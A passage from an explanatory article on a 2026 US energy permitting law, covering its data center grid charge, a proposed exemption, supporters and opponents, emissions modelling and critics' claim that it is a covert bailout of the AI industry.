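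The U.S. House's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 9340, would have turned the pledge's principles into a standard for state regulators. Under the July version, a utility's rates would recover "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade that a large customer needed, meaning the extra expense that the customer causes. As in the second row of the table, the data center would pay for its upgrades but not subsidize the old grid. For generation, though, the House bill went further than the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

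The Ratepayer Protection Act was weak because states could refuse to adopt its standard. The bill would have amended a 1978 law that requires state regulators to formally consider certain standards but lets them decline if they give reasons. *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), likewise says the bill would require them only to consider adopting the standard. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, concluded that the bill provided little new enforcement authority. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" changes states were already making, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

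This may help explain the bill's popularity. Google and Microsoft backed it, a House committee approved it 52–0, and only three members voted against it on the floor. Food & Water Watch's *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* (2026) dismissed it as dealing with a narrow set of utility costs and ignoring pollution and water supplies. Heinrich blocked an attempt to pass it quickly in the Senate because he thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

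His alternative, the GRID Savings Act, would have given the job to FERC but covered only transmission, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*. The bill would have required large customers to pay up front for network upgrades and post financial security in case their projects failed, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's outline. It would also have let them build some of the equipment themselves and given FERC one year to issue a final rule.

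| | Costs covered | How binding is it? | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | generation, transmission and distribution | voluntary | more than 300 participants |
| House Ratepayer Protection Act | upgrades of all three kinds | states must consider it but may refuse | passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| GRID Savings Act | transmission | FERC rule | not passed |
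| The Act | transmission, for eligible data centers | FERC rule | law |

The House bill offered more to households worried about the cost of new power plants. The Act is stronger on transmission because a state can't simply decline a federal rate, and because data centers help pay for the existing grid. Supporters of both bills could reasonably have wanted to combine them, so that FERC controlled transmission charges and the states handled generation and local wires.

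### The bill that would exempt some data centers

On December 3, the Senate passed S. 5848 without a recorded vote after Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who had voted for the Act, asked for unanimous consent and nobody objected. Ari Natter of Bloomberg reported that the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or related services from the requirement to pay for grid upgrades. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his account on Hill Heat, a climate blog that opposed the Act.

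The exemption began as part of a final "technical" amendment that the sponsors had meant to add to the Act before the Senate passed it in November. A narrow version is sensible because telephone, cable and internet companies run buildings full of computers that route calls and data. Under a broad definition of "computational load", such a company could have to pay a charge meant for AI data centers for carrying a town's broadband traffic.

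Earthjustice thought the wording might go much further. In an analysis of the November proposal that Johnson quotes, the group warned that an exclusion for facilities used mainly for internet access and "information services" could cover:

- cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud
- companies that run AI models for users, such as the providers of Claude and ChatGPT
- facilities for SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service

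Earthjustice called the effect uncertain, but its reading is plausible. American communications law defines an "information service" broadly, as a way to generate, store, process or retrieve information over telecommunications. An online chatbot fits that definition quite well. But a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband is an information service, so drafters who only wanted to protect broadband companies might have chosen the same term.

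A court or FERC could still read the exemption narrowly. Congress wrote the charge with AI data centers in mind, and judges are usually reluctant to read an exception so broadly that it defeats the main rule. But a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to argue for the literal meaning.

Whether a data center owes the charge could depend on whether it trains AI models or runs them for users. A data center that only trains models provides no service to the public, so it would probably still owe the charge. One that answers users' questions might qualify for the exemption, even though its effect on the power lines would be the same. Many sites do both and can switch between them as demand changes. FERC would have to decide what a building is "primarily" used for, and whether to measure that by its electricity use, equipment or revenue.

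If the exemption covered half of data center demand, the $55 billion estimate could fall to roughly $37 billion. About $27 billion would come from companies that aren't exempt, and on the earlier estimate, the exempt companies would pay about $10 billion under the old rules. Other customers would lose about half of the $35 billion benefit. If the exemption covered only telephone and cable buildings, the loss would probably be small.

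S. 5848 also contains changes that critics of the Act might like. FERC could require developers to restore land after building a line, and if they failed to, it would have to order repairs at their expense. Developers would have to keep records of their communications with landowners and follow basic standards of conduct. Another section would align the rules on when federally funded projects need environmental and historic preservation reviews, although Earthjustice said this did not fix the Act's main cuts to preservation law. Hawley had asked for stronger landowner protections, so the landowner provisions may help explain why no senator objected.

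The House will probably consider the bill around Tuesday, December 8, under a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. If 425 members vote, as they did on the Act, the bill will need 284 votes. The Act got 249. Food & Water Watch is campaigning against the exemption, and a draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), says the Senate passed it "with no debate and no vote". The letter gives the bill's number as S. 5854.

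If the bill is defeated on December 8, Republican leaders could still bring it back before this Congress ends on January 3, under a rule that requires only a simple majority. They could also ask the Senate to accept a version that names telephone and broadband facilities and explicitly excludes cloud computing and AI. That version would meet the narrower need without exempting the largest data centers.

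## Who wanted the Act, and why did environmentalists split over it?

Most of the companies and unions that build energy projects wanted the Act, whether they build solar farms or gas pipelines. Environmentalists split because the Act's permitting changes speed up both, and they disagreed about which would matter more for the climate. The AI industry also wanted easier permitting, but many of its allies had been asking for it since before the AI boom.

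### Developers, oil companies and unions

More than 300 solar and energy storage companies supported the Act, as did the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil and gas lobby, according to *Why the BAAJA Permitting Reform Bill Is Dividing Climate and Energy Advocates* (Shah, 2026).

Solar developers badly needed room on the grid. King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, report that more than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting to connect at the end of 2025. Renewables and storage made up 85% of that, though they caution that developers would never build some of the projects. Ben Norris of the Solar Energy Industries Association called the new clean power and transmission "well worth the tradeoffs", as quoted in Blum (2026), *The new energy permitting bill unites fossil fuels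 and clean power*.

Both industries also wanted permits that would survive a change of president, which the bill offered. President Biden canceled the permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline on his first day in office in 2021, and the Trump administration later suspended the five offshore wind leases. *Heinrich-backed permitting reform bill unites Big Oil, clean energy and labor* (Davis, 2026) reports that the petroleum institute's president praised the bill for providing lasting certainty and cutting duplicate reviews. ClearPath Action argued that developers would invest more if neither a lawsuit nor a new president could undo a permit years later.

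Construction unions cared more about steady work than about the kind of energy. A pipefitter can work on a gas plant, a geothermal well or a data center's cooling system. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said, "In our industry, uncertainty means one thing: unemployment." The unions for laborers and for operating engineers, who run heavy machinery, also endorsed the bill.

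The other supporters had little in common. Davis lists Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for a price on carbon, and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group that the Koch brothers founded. Twenty-one governors issued a joint statement calling for quick passage. The White House wanted faster approval of pipelines, mines and power plants.

Some utilities, though, had a reason to dislike the bill. Gilbert (2026), in *Most environmental groups don't oppose the federal permitting bill*, explains that a power line from another region lets outside companies undercut the local utility's own plants. Many utilities would therefore rather build another power plant than a long line connecting them to competitors.

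### The environmental groups

The Center for Biological Diversity called the bill a "climate kill shot", and Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, used a similar phrase in *The Permitting Bill Is The Fossil Fuel Industry’s Climate Action Kill Switch* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project objected to both the bill and its rushed process. Food & Water Watch joined the coalition of 185 groups that opposed the bill as a gift to data centers.

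Some of the Act's opponents generally support new construction. Gilbert describes the climate writer Bill McKibben as partly sympathetic to the movement to build housing and clean energy faster. But Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, quotes McKibben as saying it would be "highly ironic" for Congress to make data centers easier to build right after voters had rebelled against them.

Other groups wanted the power lines but not the rest. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC, 2026) called the grid reforms critically important and the changes to environmental law "significant and concerning". It worked with senators on fixes in the hope of supporting the bill, but complained in November that the senators had not considered most of the fixes. In October, John Podesta, a former senior climate adviser to President Biden, warned that the bill would hand Trump "a loaded howitzer"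 unless lawmakers neutralized a key provision, according to Heatmap News' *John Podesta Says Permitting Deal Hands Trump ‘a Loaded Howitzer’* (2026). The November amendment came out 11 days after his warning.

Gilbert, a wildlife biologist, tracked the positions of the 100 largest American environmental groups until November 4. Only 27 had taken a public position. The opposed groups had combined budgets of about $700 million, and the few supporters had about $80 million. Groups with mixed or undecided views had $2.3 billion, of which The Nature Conservancy accounted for $1.4 billion.

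The title of Gilbert's article is therefore accurate, but mostly because 73 of the groups had taken no public position. A group that buys land for nature reserves might avoid a national fight over permits whatever its staff think of the bill. Among the large groups that had taken a side, opponents had far more money. The count also leaves out some supporters, such as Citizens' Climate Lobby, because they were too small or focused only on climate.

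### Why Tribes objected

CBS News described the final fight as unions and the clean energy industry against environmental and tribal groups. The main tribal complaint was about historic preservation. Many burial grounds and sacred places lie on land that Tribes no longer own. A Tribe can't refuse permission for a pipeline there, so its influence depends largely on the federal government's duty to consult it and on a court's power to enforce that duty.

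The Act keeps the duty, but the section that Cortez Masto wanted removed weakens that power. The limits on NEPA lawsuits add to the problem because Tribes often use both laws in the same case.

The fight over the Dakota Access oil pipeline shows what Tribes could win under the old rules. In 2016 a judge refused the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's request to stop construction over damage to historic sites. The Tribe kept suing, and in 2020 the same judge found that the Army Corps of Engineers had not properly studied the risk of a spill. The judge canceled the pipeline's permission to cross under Lake Oahe, which supplies the Tribe's water. An appeals court upheld that ruling but let the oil keep flowing. Under the Act, the judge could have demanded a better study but could not have used a NEPA violation as grounds to cancel the permission.

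So even the old rules gave the Tribe only part of what it wanted, four years late. But the risk of losing a permit gives a company a reason to negotiate with a Tribe before digging, and the Act reduces that risk. Some Tribes, however, produce oil and gas or want to build solar farms, and slow federal reviews delay their projects too.

### Does faster permitting help clean energy more?

Bittle and Corona (2026), in *The bipartisan energy bill tearing the climate movement apart*, describe the disagreement as a choice between building renewables and blocking fossil fuels. Supporters thought building mattered more. Most of the power plants now waiting for a grid connection are clean, so they argued that a larger grid would mainly connect clean power. Canary Media's *Permitting reform is a big, controversial bet* reports that clean energy backers also expected the bill to help renewables and the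 grid more than fossil fuels.

Supporters could also point out that slow reviews delay power lines more than pipelines. King and colleagues cite data on environmental impact statements that agencies began after 2009. The median statement took 34 months for a power line and 15 months for a pipeline. If the Act cut both to a year, it would save 22 months for the power line and only three for the pipeline.

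Opponents could reply that slow studies have been a smaller problem for pipeline companies than lawsuits and state water certification, which have stopped more pipelines and which the Act weakens. Boudreau (2026), in *Why green groups won't endorse the Senate permitting deal*, reports that environmental groups also expected the promise of permit certainty to favor fossil fuels. The Act protects a project only once it has every federal permit it needs. The Trump administration will decide which projects reach that point over the next two years, and it likes pipelines much more than wind farms.

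That argument is good for the next two years but weaker for the following twenty. A later administration could approve wind farms under the same rules, and most solar farms are on private land, where they may need little from federal agencies except a grid connection. But a gas plant or export terminal that opens in 2029 could still be running in 2060.

### What the emissions models found

Several research teams tried to estimate the two effects. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on the Power Sector* and King and colleagues' study examine the September bill. C2ES's *Bipartisan Transmission Reforms Would Boost Clean Energy* presents a study conducted with the consultancy Greenline Insights. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) compares those three studies and adds its own. No independent model of the final text seems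 to exist yet.

| Study | Emissions covered | Change with the bill, million metric tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future | power plants | 50–175 lower in 2040 |
| King and colleagues | whole US economy | 5–148 lower in 2040 |
| C2ES and Greenline | power plants | 173 lower in 2035 |
| NRDC, favorable case | power plants | 54 lower in 2038 |
| NRDC, unfavorable case | power plants | 30 higher in 2038 |

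C2ES has an interest in the result because its sister organization, C2ES Action, lobbied for the bill. NRDC wanted a different bill. Resources for the Future does not take positions on legislation.

Each model calculates the cheapest set of power plants and transmission lines that can meet expected demand. The researchers then make transmission easier to build in the model, as the bill would, and run it again. More lines connect more wind and solar farms, which displace coal and gas. In the C2ES and Greenline study, gas supplies 36% of the country's electricity in 2035 instead of 44%.

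These gains are modest. Resources for the Future estimated that the bill would prevent about 1.8 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions through 2041, as much as American energy use now produces in four to five months.

NRDC had three main objections to the other studies. The first was that they credited the bill with emissions cuts from an existing rule, FERC's Order 1920, which since 2024 has required regions to plan transmission at least 20 years ahead. In NRDC's favorable case, the bill cuts emissions by 54 million tons in 2038 and Order 1920 cuts another 39 million. By 2050, the bill cuts 33 million and the rule cuts 74 million. The bill still deserves some credit for making the rule permanent, because a later FERC could otherwise repeal it.

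NRDC also objected that the others assumed the Trump administration would stop obstructing wind and solar once the bill passed. If officials keep finding ways to withhold permits through 2028, the benefits will arrive later.

The most important objection is that the Act could lead companies to build more data centers, or make gas so cheap that utilities burn more of it. Most of the studies assume the same electricity demand with and without the bill, and the models would overstate the climate benefit if either happened. NRDC's unfavorable case assumes that both happen, with gas at $2.75 per million British thermal units by 2050 instead of $4.64. Emissions are then 165 million tons higher that year.

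But NRDC did not model the same assumptions without the bill, so its analysis can't show how much of the increase the bill would cause. The gas price comes from a government scenario that assumes better geology and drilling, which the Act doesn't change. NRDC acknowledged that it could not attribute these conditions entirely to the bill. The case is more useful as a warning about cheap gas and rapid data center growth than as a forecast of the Act's effects.

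Kevin Kircher of Purdue University, who also co-wrote the critical brief for congressional staff on affordability, reached the opposite conclusion from most of the modelers. *Potential impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Kircher, 2026) compares 2025 as it happened with a 2025 in which the bill was fully in effect. Kircher found at least a 75% probability that the bill would raise US energy emissions, and the same probability that it would increase deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He estimated that each extra kilowatt-hour of clean electricity would come with 1.7 kilograms of extra greenhouse gases from fossil fuels, while a typical coal plant emits about 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour.

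Kircher counted more kinds of fossil fuel use than the power plant studies did. King and colleagues also covered the whole economy, but they modeled mainly power lines, gas pipelines and the data center charge, and left out some provisions that could help drilling or mining. However, a comparison based on one past year may miss benefits that grow as renewables get cheaper and the grid expands. A probabilistic model like Kircher's also depends heavily on the range of values its author considers plausible for each uncertain input, and few people have experience with a law like this one.

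### Gas that other countries burn

King and colleagues expected exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled into a liquid for shipping, to grow by 76–145% without the bill. The bill would raise exports by another 8–15%. Because the gas is burned abroad, official US emissions totals leave out the resulting carbon dioxide.

The missing emissions could be large. The United States exported about 15 billion cubic feet of LNG a day in 2025. If the growth starts from that level, the bill would add roughly 2–5.5 billion cubic feet a day. Burning that much gas would release about 40–110 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, similar to many of the domestic savings in the table.

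The effect on the climate depends on what the buyers would have used instead. A gas plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same electricity, so replacing coal could lower world emissions if little methane leaks along the way. Emissions would rise if the gas replaced wind and solar or led people to use more energy. The Act will probably reduce emissions within the United States somewhat, but it could raise or lower the world's emissions.

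C2ES and Greenline estimated that delaying reform until 2030 would give up 800 million metric tons of emissions cuts through 2040. But opponents who wanted to negotiate again in January 2027 were asking for a much shorter delay. The estimate is more relevant if Trump would have vetoed any bill they preferred, forcing them to wait for the next president.

### Electricity bills and jobs

A second Rhodium study, *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the bill would save the average household $41–66 in 2035. C2ES and Greenline estimated savings of $2.5 billion for all households that year, or about $19 each. The data center charge alone would probably save a household less than that. Most of the difference comes from cheaper electricity, because new lines bring in power from places where it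 costs less.

Kolus and colleagues expected electricity prices to fall in at least 46 states. But in one of their scenarios, higher LNG exports raise gas prices in the 2030s, making electricity more expensive in some states than it would be without the bill. They also assumed that the bill would stop data centers from shifting infrastructure costs to other customers, but whether it does depends on the rules FERC writes.

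Heinrich has claimed that the law will create more than 100,000 jobs. He argues in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy* that the country can't create construction jobs while projects spend decades waiting for permits. It is unclear which study the number comes from. NRDC says that C2ES and Greenline used IMPLAN, a program that can estimate jobs as well as economic growth.

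IMPLAN and similar models start with expected construction spending. They multiply it by the number of workers each industry needs per dollar, then add jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages. The totals often count job-years, so 10,000 people working for ten years count as 100,000. The models also tend to leave out the other jobs these people could have had, which matters when data center builders are already competing for the same electricians.

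A claim of 100,000 jobs is plausible for a law that could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in construction. But even if all of those jobs lasted, they would be less than 0.1% of American employment. Kircher also expected the bill to add jobs, but more of them in fossil fuels than in clean electricity, which would suit pipefitters but not climate groups hoping for green jobs.

### What did the AI industry ask for?

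In September 2025, a coalition wrote a letter urging Congress to pass permitting reform before the congressional term ended. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative technology think tank, published the letter. Its signatories included the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The signatories wrote that faster permitting would let American companies "build the data centers needed to lead in artificial intelligence".

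Johnson argues that the bill met all the coalition's demands "exactly". The coalition asked Congress to pass the main provisions of the SPEED Act, limit states' power to block projects over water quality, and speed up approval of power lines while charging the customers who benefit from them.

Johnson is mostly right about those three requests. The November amendment, which came after Johnson wrote, softened the water provisions a little, but the Act still gives the coalition most of what it asked for.

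Johnson overstates the claim by treating the letter as a complete list of what the industry wanted. Data center companies also wanted the same treatment as other large electricity users, but the Act imposes a charge that applies only to computing. The industry would surely have left that charge out if it had written the bill.

Johnson also calls the signatories "front groups" for the data center industry. That description doesn't fit the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers or the American Council on Renewable Energy, which all signed and are all much older than the AI boom. Mining companies and LNG exporters, which signed through their trade groups, had obvious reasons to want faster permits regardless of AI.

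Congress had been trying to pass similar changes for years. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia released a permitting bill in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Senate rejected it that December. A second bill, by Manchin and John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, passed their committee 15–4 in 2024 but never reached a floor vote. So AI doesn't explain where most of the Act's ideas came from, but it may help explain why they finally passed. Electricity demand was growing again, and energy lobbyists had a new argument. Johnson describes a January 2026 conference at which they agreed with Energy Secretary Chris Wright that slow permits threatened data centers and AI.

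Some AI companies did have urgent energy supply problems. Oracle was preparing to truck liquefied gas to Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45-gigawatt data center in New Mexico, because its pipeline was delayed. Johnson uses the case to show how much the industry needed the bill. But state permits caused the delay, and the Act doesn't change most of those.

Johnson reports that by mid-October most of the letter's signatories had publicly embraced the bill and none had opposed it. This suggests that the industry found the package acceptable despite the new charge, which would add little to the cost of a large AI data center. It doesn't show how hard any company lobbied for the bill, or whether any privately tried to weaken the charge.

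Federal lobbying reports may eventually help show who wanted the Act. Companies and trade groups file them every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on. Capito introduced the bill on the last day of the third quarter, so most lobbying on it belongs in the fourth-quarter reports, due on January 20, 2027. Those reports will show which AI companies contacted Congress about the bill, but the companies don't have to disclose what they asked for or how much they spent on any one bill.

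## Why do critics call the Act a bailout?

Critics call the Act a bailout because they think the AI industry is in financial trouble and Congress is helping it with looser rules instead of cash. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Cheryl Block, who counts some looser rules as bailouts. But under Block's definition, the government must also intend to save companies from failing, which is much harder to show than that it did the industry a favor.

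The charge was nearly two weeks old when The Nation published its article. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, used the phrase "backdoor bailout" on November 13 in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026). Four days later, Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, called the bill a "regulatory AI bailout" in *Comments from the Editors* (2026), a newsletter piece written with Kristina Karlsson.

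Dylan Gyauch-Lewis and Matthew Scherer, who wrote the article in The Nation, both come from groups that criticize corporate power. Gyauch-Lewis writes for the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the federal government. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He works on technology policy and market concentration, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026).

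### The argument in The Nation

Having conceded that the bill commits no taxpayer money to a rescue, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue roughly as follows:

1. A government can rescue companies covertly, through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition.
2. AI companies and their investors have created the largest investment bubble in history, and they are preparing for a federal rescue.
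3. The bill turns many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law and helps it build more data centers.
4. It thereby helps to place AI beyond "the basic forces of market discipline".
5. The industry's allies rushed the bill through before Democrats took over Congress, because they wanted deeper and more lasting protection than the piecemeal favors they had won so far.

They conclude that the bill has "all the hallmarks of a covert bailout".

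The claim about energy policies is mostly right, since the Act gives the data center lobby and its allies most of what they requested in 2025. The claim about market discipline is weaker, because the Act doesn't lend money to AI companies, guarantee their debts or cap their losses. Market discipline means that investors and managers are more careful because they lose their own money when they bet badly. If a company spends $40 billion on a data center and the customers don't come, its shareholders and lenders still lose about as much as they would have without the Act. The Act mainly reduces the risk that a lawsuit or a missing permit will delay the power supply, a risk that wind farms and pipelines also face.

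Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also write that the bill would "set the stage" for protecting the industry from responsibility later. Raskin and Karlsson more plainly call the bill the first phase of a bailout and expect a second, financial phase at taxpayers' expense. Their forecast may be right, but the president or Congress would have to choose that second phase, and the Act doesn't commit them to it.

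The timing fits the critics' story, but supporters in both parties also had other reasons to hurry.

### What Block means by a covert bailout

Many savings and loans, which took deposits and made home mortgages, failed in the 1980s. While the government was cleaning up after the crisis, Block (1992), who taught law at George Washington University, complained in *Overt and Covert Bailouts* that the press used the word "bailout" loosely. She defined it as government help "specifically designed or intended" to assist enterprises in financial distress and prevent their failure.

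A bailout under this definition doesn't have to succeed or cost taxpayers anything. In 1979, Congress agreed to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of the carmaker Chrysler's debt. Chrysler repaid its guaranteed loans years early, and the Treasury made $311 million by selling its rights to buy Chrysler shares. Block still counts this as a bailout because the government took a risk that commercial lenders refused. So the concession about taxpayer money doesn't defeat Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's argument.

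An overt bailout is explicit, and usually takes the form of cash, a loan or a loan guarantee. A covert bailout is less direct, as Block's examples show:

- **Tax breaks.** In 1981 Congress made it cheaper for healthy thrifts to take over failing ones. It let the mergers go ahead tax-free and stopped taxing the aid that the thrifts' federal insurer paid them. Congress repealed the breaks in 1986 and later paid for a far larger rescue.
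- **Looser regulation.** Also in 1981, Congress relaxed air pollution rules for steel companies. A House committee limited the relief to steel because no other industry was suffering "such unique hardship".
- **Protection from imports.** In 1983 the Reagan administration put quotas and higher tariffs on foreign motorcycles with engines over 700 cubic centimeters. The order didn't mention Harley-Davidson, the only American company making engines that large.

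The steel law is the closest of these to the Act because it also weakened environmental rules. But Congress wrote it for one industry and openly gave that industry's hardship as the reason.

To meet the general definition, a covert bailout must still be intended to rescue companies in distress. Block excludes help that reaches a company as an unintended by-product of some other policy. She also distinguishes bailouts from "incentive subsidies", such as tax credits for research or hiring, which encourage an activity whether or not the company is healthy.

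Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe covert bailouts as designed to hide their purpose and beneficiaries. That description is too strict to fit Block's own 1981 examples, since Congress publicly explained both measures as help for troubled companies.

### The savings and loan comparison

Scherer had applied Block's ideas to AI months before Capito introduced the permitting bill, in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. The article in The Nation links to this work for its claim about hallmarks. Scherer traces the word "bailout" to the sea, where a crew bails water out of a damaged boat to keep it afloat until someone can repair it. In business, he writes, a bailout is emergency action to save a company that would otherwise go bankrupt.

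Scherer treats the government's first response to the thrift crisis as a covert bailout. Thrifts had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates, so when interest rates soared after 1979, many had to pay depositors more than those mortgages earned. Congress gave thrifts the tax breaks that Block describes, and the Reagan administration loosened rules meant to limit their risk-taking. Many thrifts then attracted deposits with unsustainably high interest rates and made riskier loans. When those loans went bad, Congress had to intervene again, and Scherer puts the final cost at $160 billion.

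Raskin and Karlsson compare the permitting bill with two laws from 1980 and 1982 that freed thrifts from restrictions. Congress hoped this would help thrifts survive, but Raskin and Karlsson say the laws "only drove greater risk taking" and failed to prevent a crash.

The comparison has some merit. If easier permits lead companies to build data centers that nobody turns out to need, a later crash would be larger, and so would the pressure for a rescue. But deregulating thrifts was especially dangerous because the federal government insured their deposits. An insolvent thrift could gamble with insured money, and its owners kept any winnings while the insurer covered the losses. AI companies mostly borrow from investors who have no such guarantee, so they have good reason to check whether the company can repay them. The Act also probably adds few data centers before 2030, so for now it can't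 contribute much to overbuilding.

### Does a law that also helps mines and wind farms count?

Most projects that benefit from the Act have no direct connection to AI. In October, *Democrats for a Dirty Deal* (Johnson, 2026) listed nine trade groups that Senate Democrats had promoted as supporters of the bill. They included the main lobbies for oil, natural gas, chemicals and manufacturing. Only one, the Information Technology Industry Council, specifically represented technology companies.

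*Turn Off the BAAJA AI-Bailout Bulldozer* (Johnson, 2026) attacks the law as an AI bailout, but warns that it would also help uranium mines, logging and President Trump's plans for a public golf course in Washington. Crews cut down at least 400 trees at the golf course in October before a federal judge stopped them. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that Johnson quotes, thought the bill would probably prevent such an order, because the lawsuit relied on NEPA. The same limit on judges protects a data center's gas pipeline.

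A law written in general terms can still rescue one company. In 1971 Congress offered loan guarantees to any business that met certain conditions. But it capped the total at $250 million, exactly the amount that the aircraft maker Lockheed wanted, and ended the program after two years. Block notes that no other company ever received a guarantee. The Act's main permitting changes don't seem to be similarly tailored. Companies that build mines or solar farms can use them now, and could still use them if every AI company failed.

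The critics' best reply is that the industry needs electricity more than anything else the government could easily provide. The AI Now Institute calls power AI's "biggest constraint", in a passage that Johnson quotes, and argues that the bill lets companies "double down on their speculative bets". A general law that makes power easier to get may therefore help the AI industry more than others.

Block also allows for "mixed-motive" bailouts, in which a rescue is only one of the government's aims. Her examples include a 1970 law that let struggling newspapers cooperate with competitors in ways that antitrust law might otherwise have forbidden. Congress wanted to preserve independent reporting as well as the newspapers. Block warns that these other aims can obscure a rescue, especially if lobbyists influence the wording.

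So the Act could be partly a bailout even though it also helps mines and wind farms. But critics need evidence that rescuing AI companies was one of its purposes, and the size of the benefit to those companies isn't enough to show that. A cut in fuel taxes would help a struggling airline more than a healthy one, but it wouldn't be an airline bailout unless lawmakers passed it partly for that reason.

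Scherer has some evidence that officials worry about a collapse. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession" and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Sacks later said he was puzzled that anyone took this as support for a bailout. His comment suggests that the White House had a motive to keep AI investment going. But it does little to explain why 62 senators voted for a permitting bill a year later, and Congress had considered similar permitting changes before ChatGPT existed.

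### Can a bailout make its beneficiaries pay more?

The Act's special charge on data centers doesn't rule out a bailout, because rescues often come with conditions. Before Chrysler could use its federal guarantees, it had to line up $1.43 billion in help from banks, workers, suppliers, state governments and others. A company is still bailed out if it gains more from the help than it loses from the conditions.

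The AI Now Institute argues that data centers gain much more, and dismisses the bill's protections for ratepayers as "token". This is probably right for some projects. A developer would gladly pay an extra annual charge of a third of 1% of a project's cost to avoid two years in court over its pipeline. But a data center on private land that needs no new pipeline may gain little from the faster permits and still owe the charge, so the Act could easily be a net loss for its owner.

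Raskin and Karlsson object that the charge encourages companies to leave the grid and build their own gas plants, "now without public input". The claim about public input is overstated, because these plants still need state and often local approval. The objection is also hard to reconcile with calling the charge "token", since a trivial charge wouldn't drive many companies off the grid. Both criticisms can hold if building a gas plant on site already looks faster than waiting for a grid connection, so that even a small charge is enough to make companies leave.

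The charge on data centers is still a problem for the bailout theory. Chrysler's banks and workers made concessions to keep the company in business, but the money from data centers goes to other electricity customers and doesn't help data center companies survive. If Congress thought these companies were close to failing, it would be odd to single them out for a new cost.

### Was the purpose hidden?

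The Act's connection to AI was public well before the votes. The Revolving Door Project made the link the day after the midterms in *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers, According to the AI Industry* (Brown, 2026). Chow's "massive giveaway" article appeared nine days before the Senate passed the bill.

Supporters of permitting reform had also mentioned AI openly. Mike Sommers, head of the American Petroleum Institute, said the country needed a major permitting bill to "win the AI race with China", according to Axios' *Oil and gas lobby sees AI boost for 2025 permitting overhaul* (2025). E&E News' *Can Big Tech save the permitting talks?* reports that Senate Democrats hoped Trump's wish to beat China in AI would soften his opposition to offshore wind and help restart negotiations.

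The critics can reply that Congress disguised the reason for the help, even if everyone knew who would receive it. Scherer makes this kind of argument about a different measure, Trump's August 2025 order telling regulators to make it easier for workers' retirement accounts to invest in private markets. The order presented this as an opportunity for workers, but Scherer argues that the real aim was to rescue private equity and credit funds that needed new investors to pay off the old ones. He points to the industry's long lobbying campaign and to the funds that later limited withdrawals because too many investors wanted their money back.

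In the retirement example, Scherer's suspicion is plausible mainly because of the funds' trouble in paying investors. The charge that the Act is a bailout needs equally good evidence that AI companies are in trouble and that lawmakers were responding to it. The mention of affordability and jobs in the Act's title and the data center lobby's request for faster permits are weak evidence, because most laws have appealing titles and lobbyists ask for help in good times as well as bad.

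Scherer also expected AI companies to argue for a rescue by saying that the United States must beat China. Sommers did use that argument, but to promote changes that his members in the oil and gas industry wanted. This looks more like an old industry using AI to sell its proposals than a secret rescue of AI companies.

A bailout can also be hidden because it appears in no budget. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block (2010) called for the government to account openly for rescues it carries out through taxes and regulation. One of her examples of hidden help after the 2008 financial crisis is a 2009 tax change that let businesses apply new losses to earlier years' profits (Washington University in St. Louis, *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*).

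Officials can estimate what a tax break costs the Treasury, but nobody adds up the harm to neighbors, wildlife or a Tribe when a weaker environmental review leads to damage. The critics are right that the Act's help for AI is hard to see in this sense. That doesn't make the Act a bailout, because its help for wind farms is equally hard to see.

### Does the industry have to be in trouble?

The critics' own definitions of a bailout require some danger of failure. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say that covert bailouts prop up "distressed businesses". The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support for a company or industry "to prevent its collapse".

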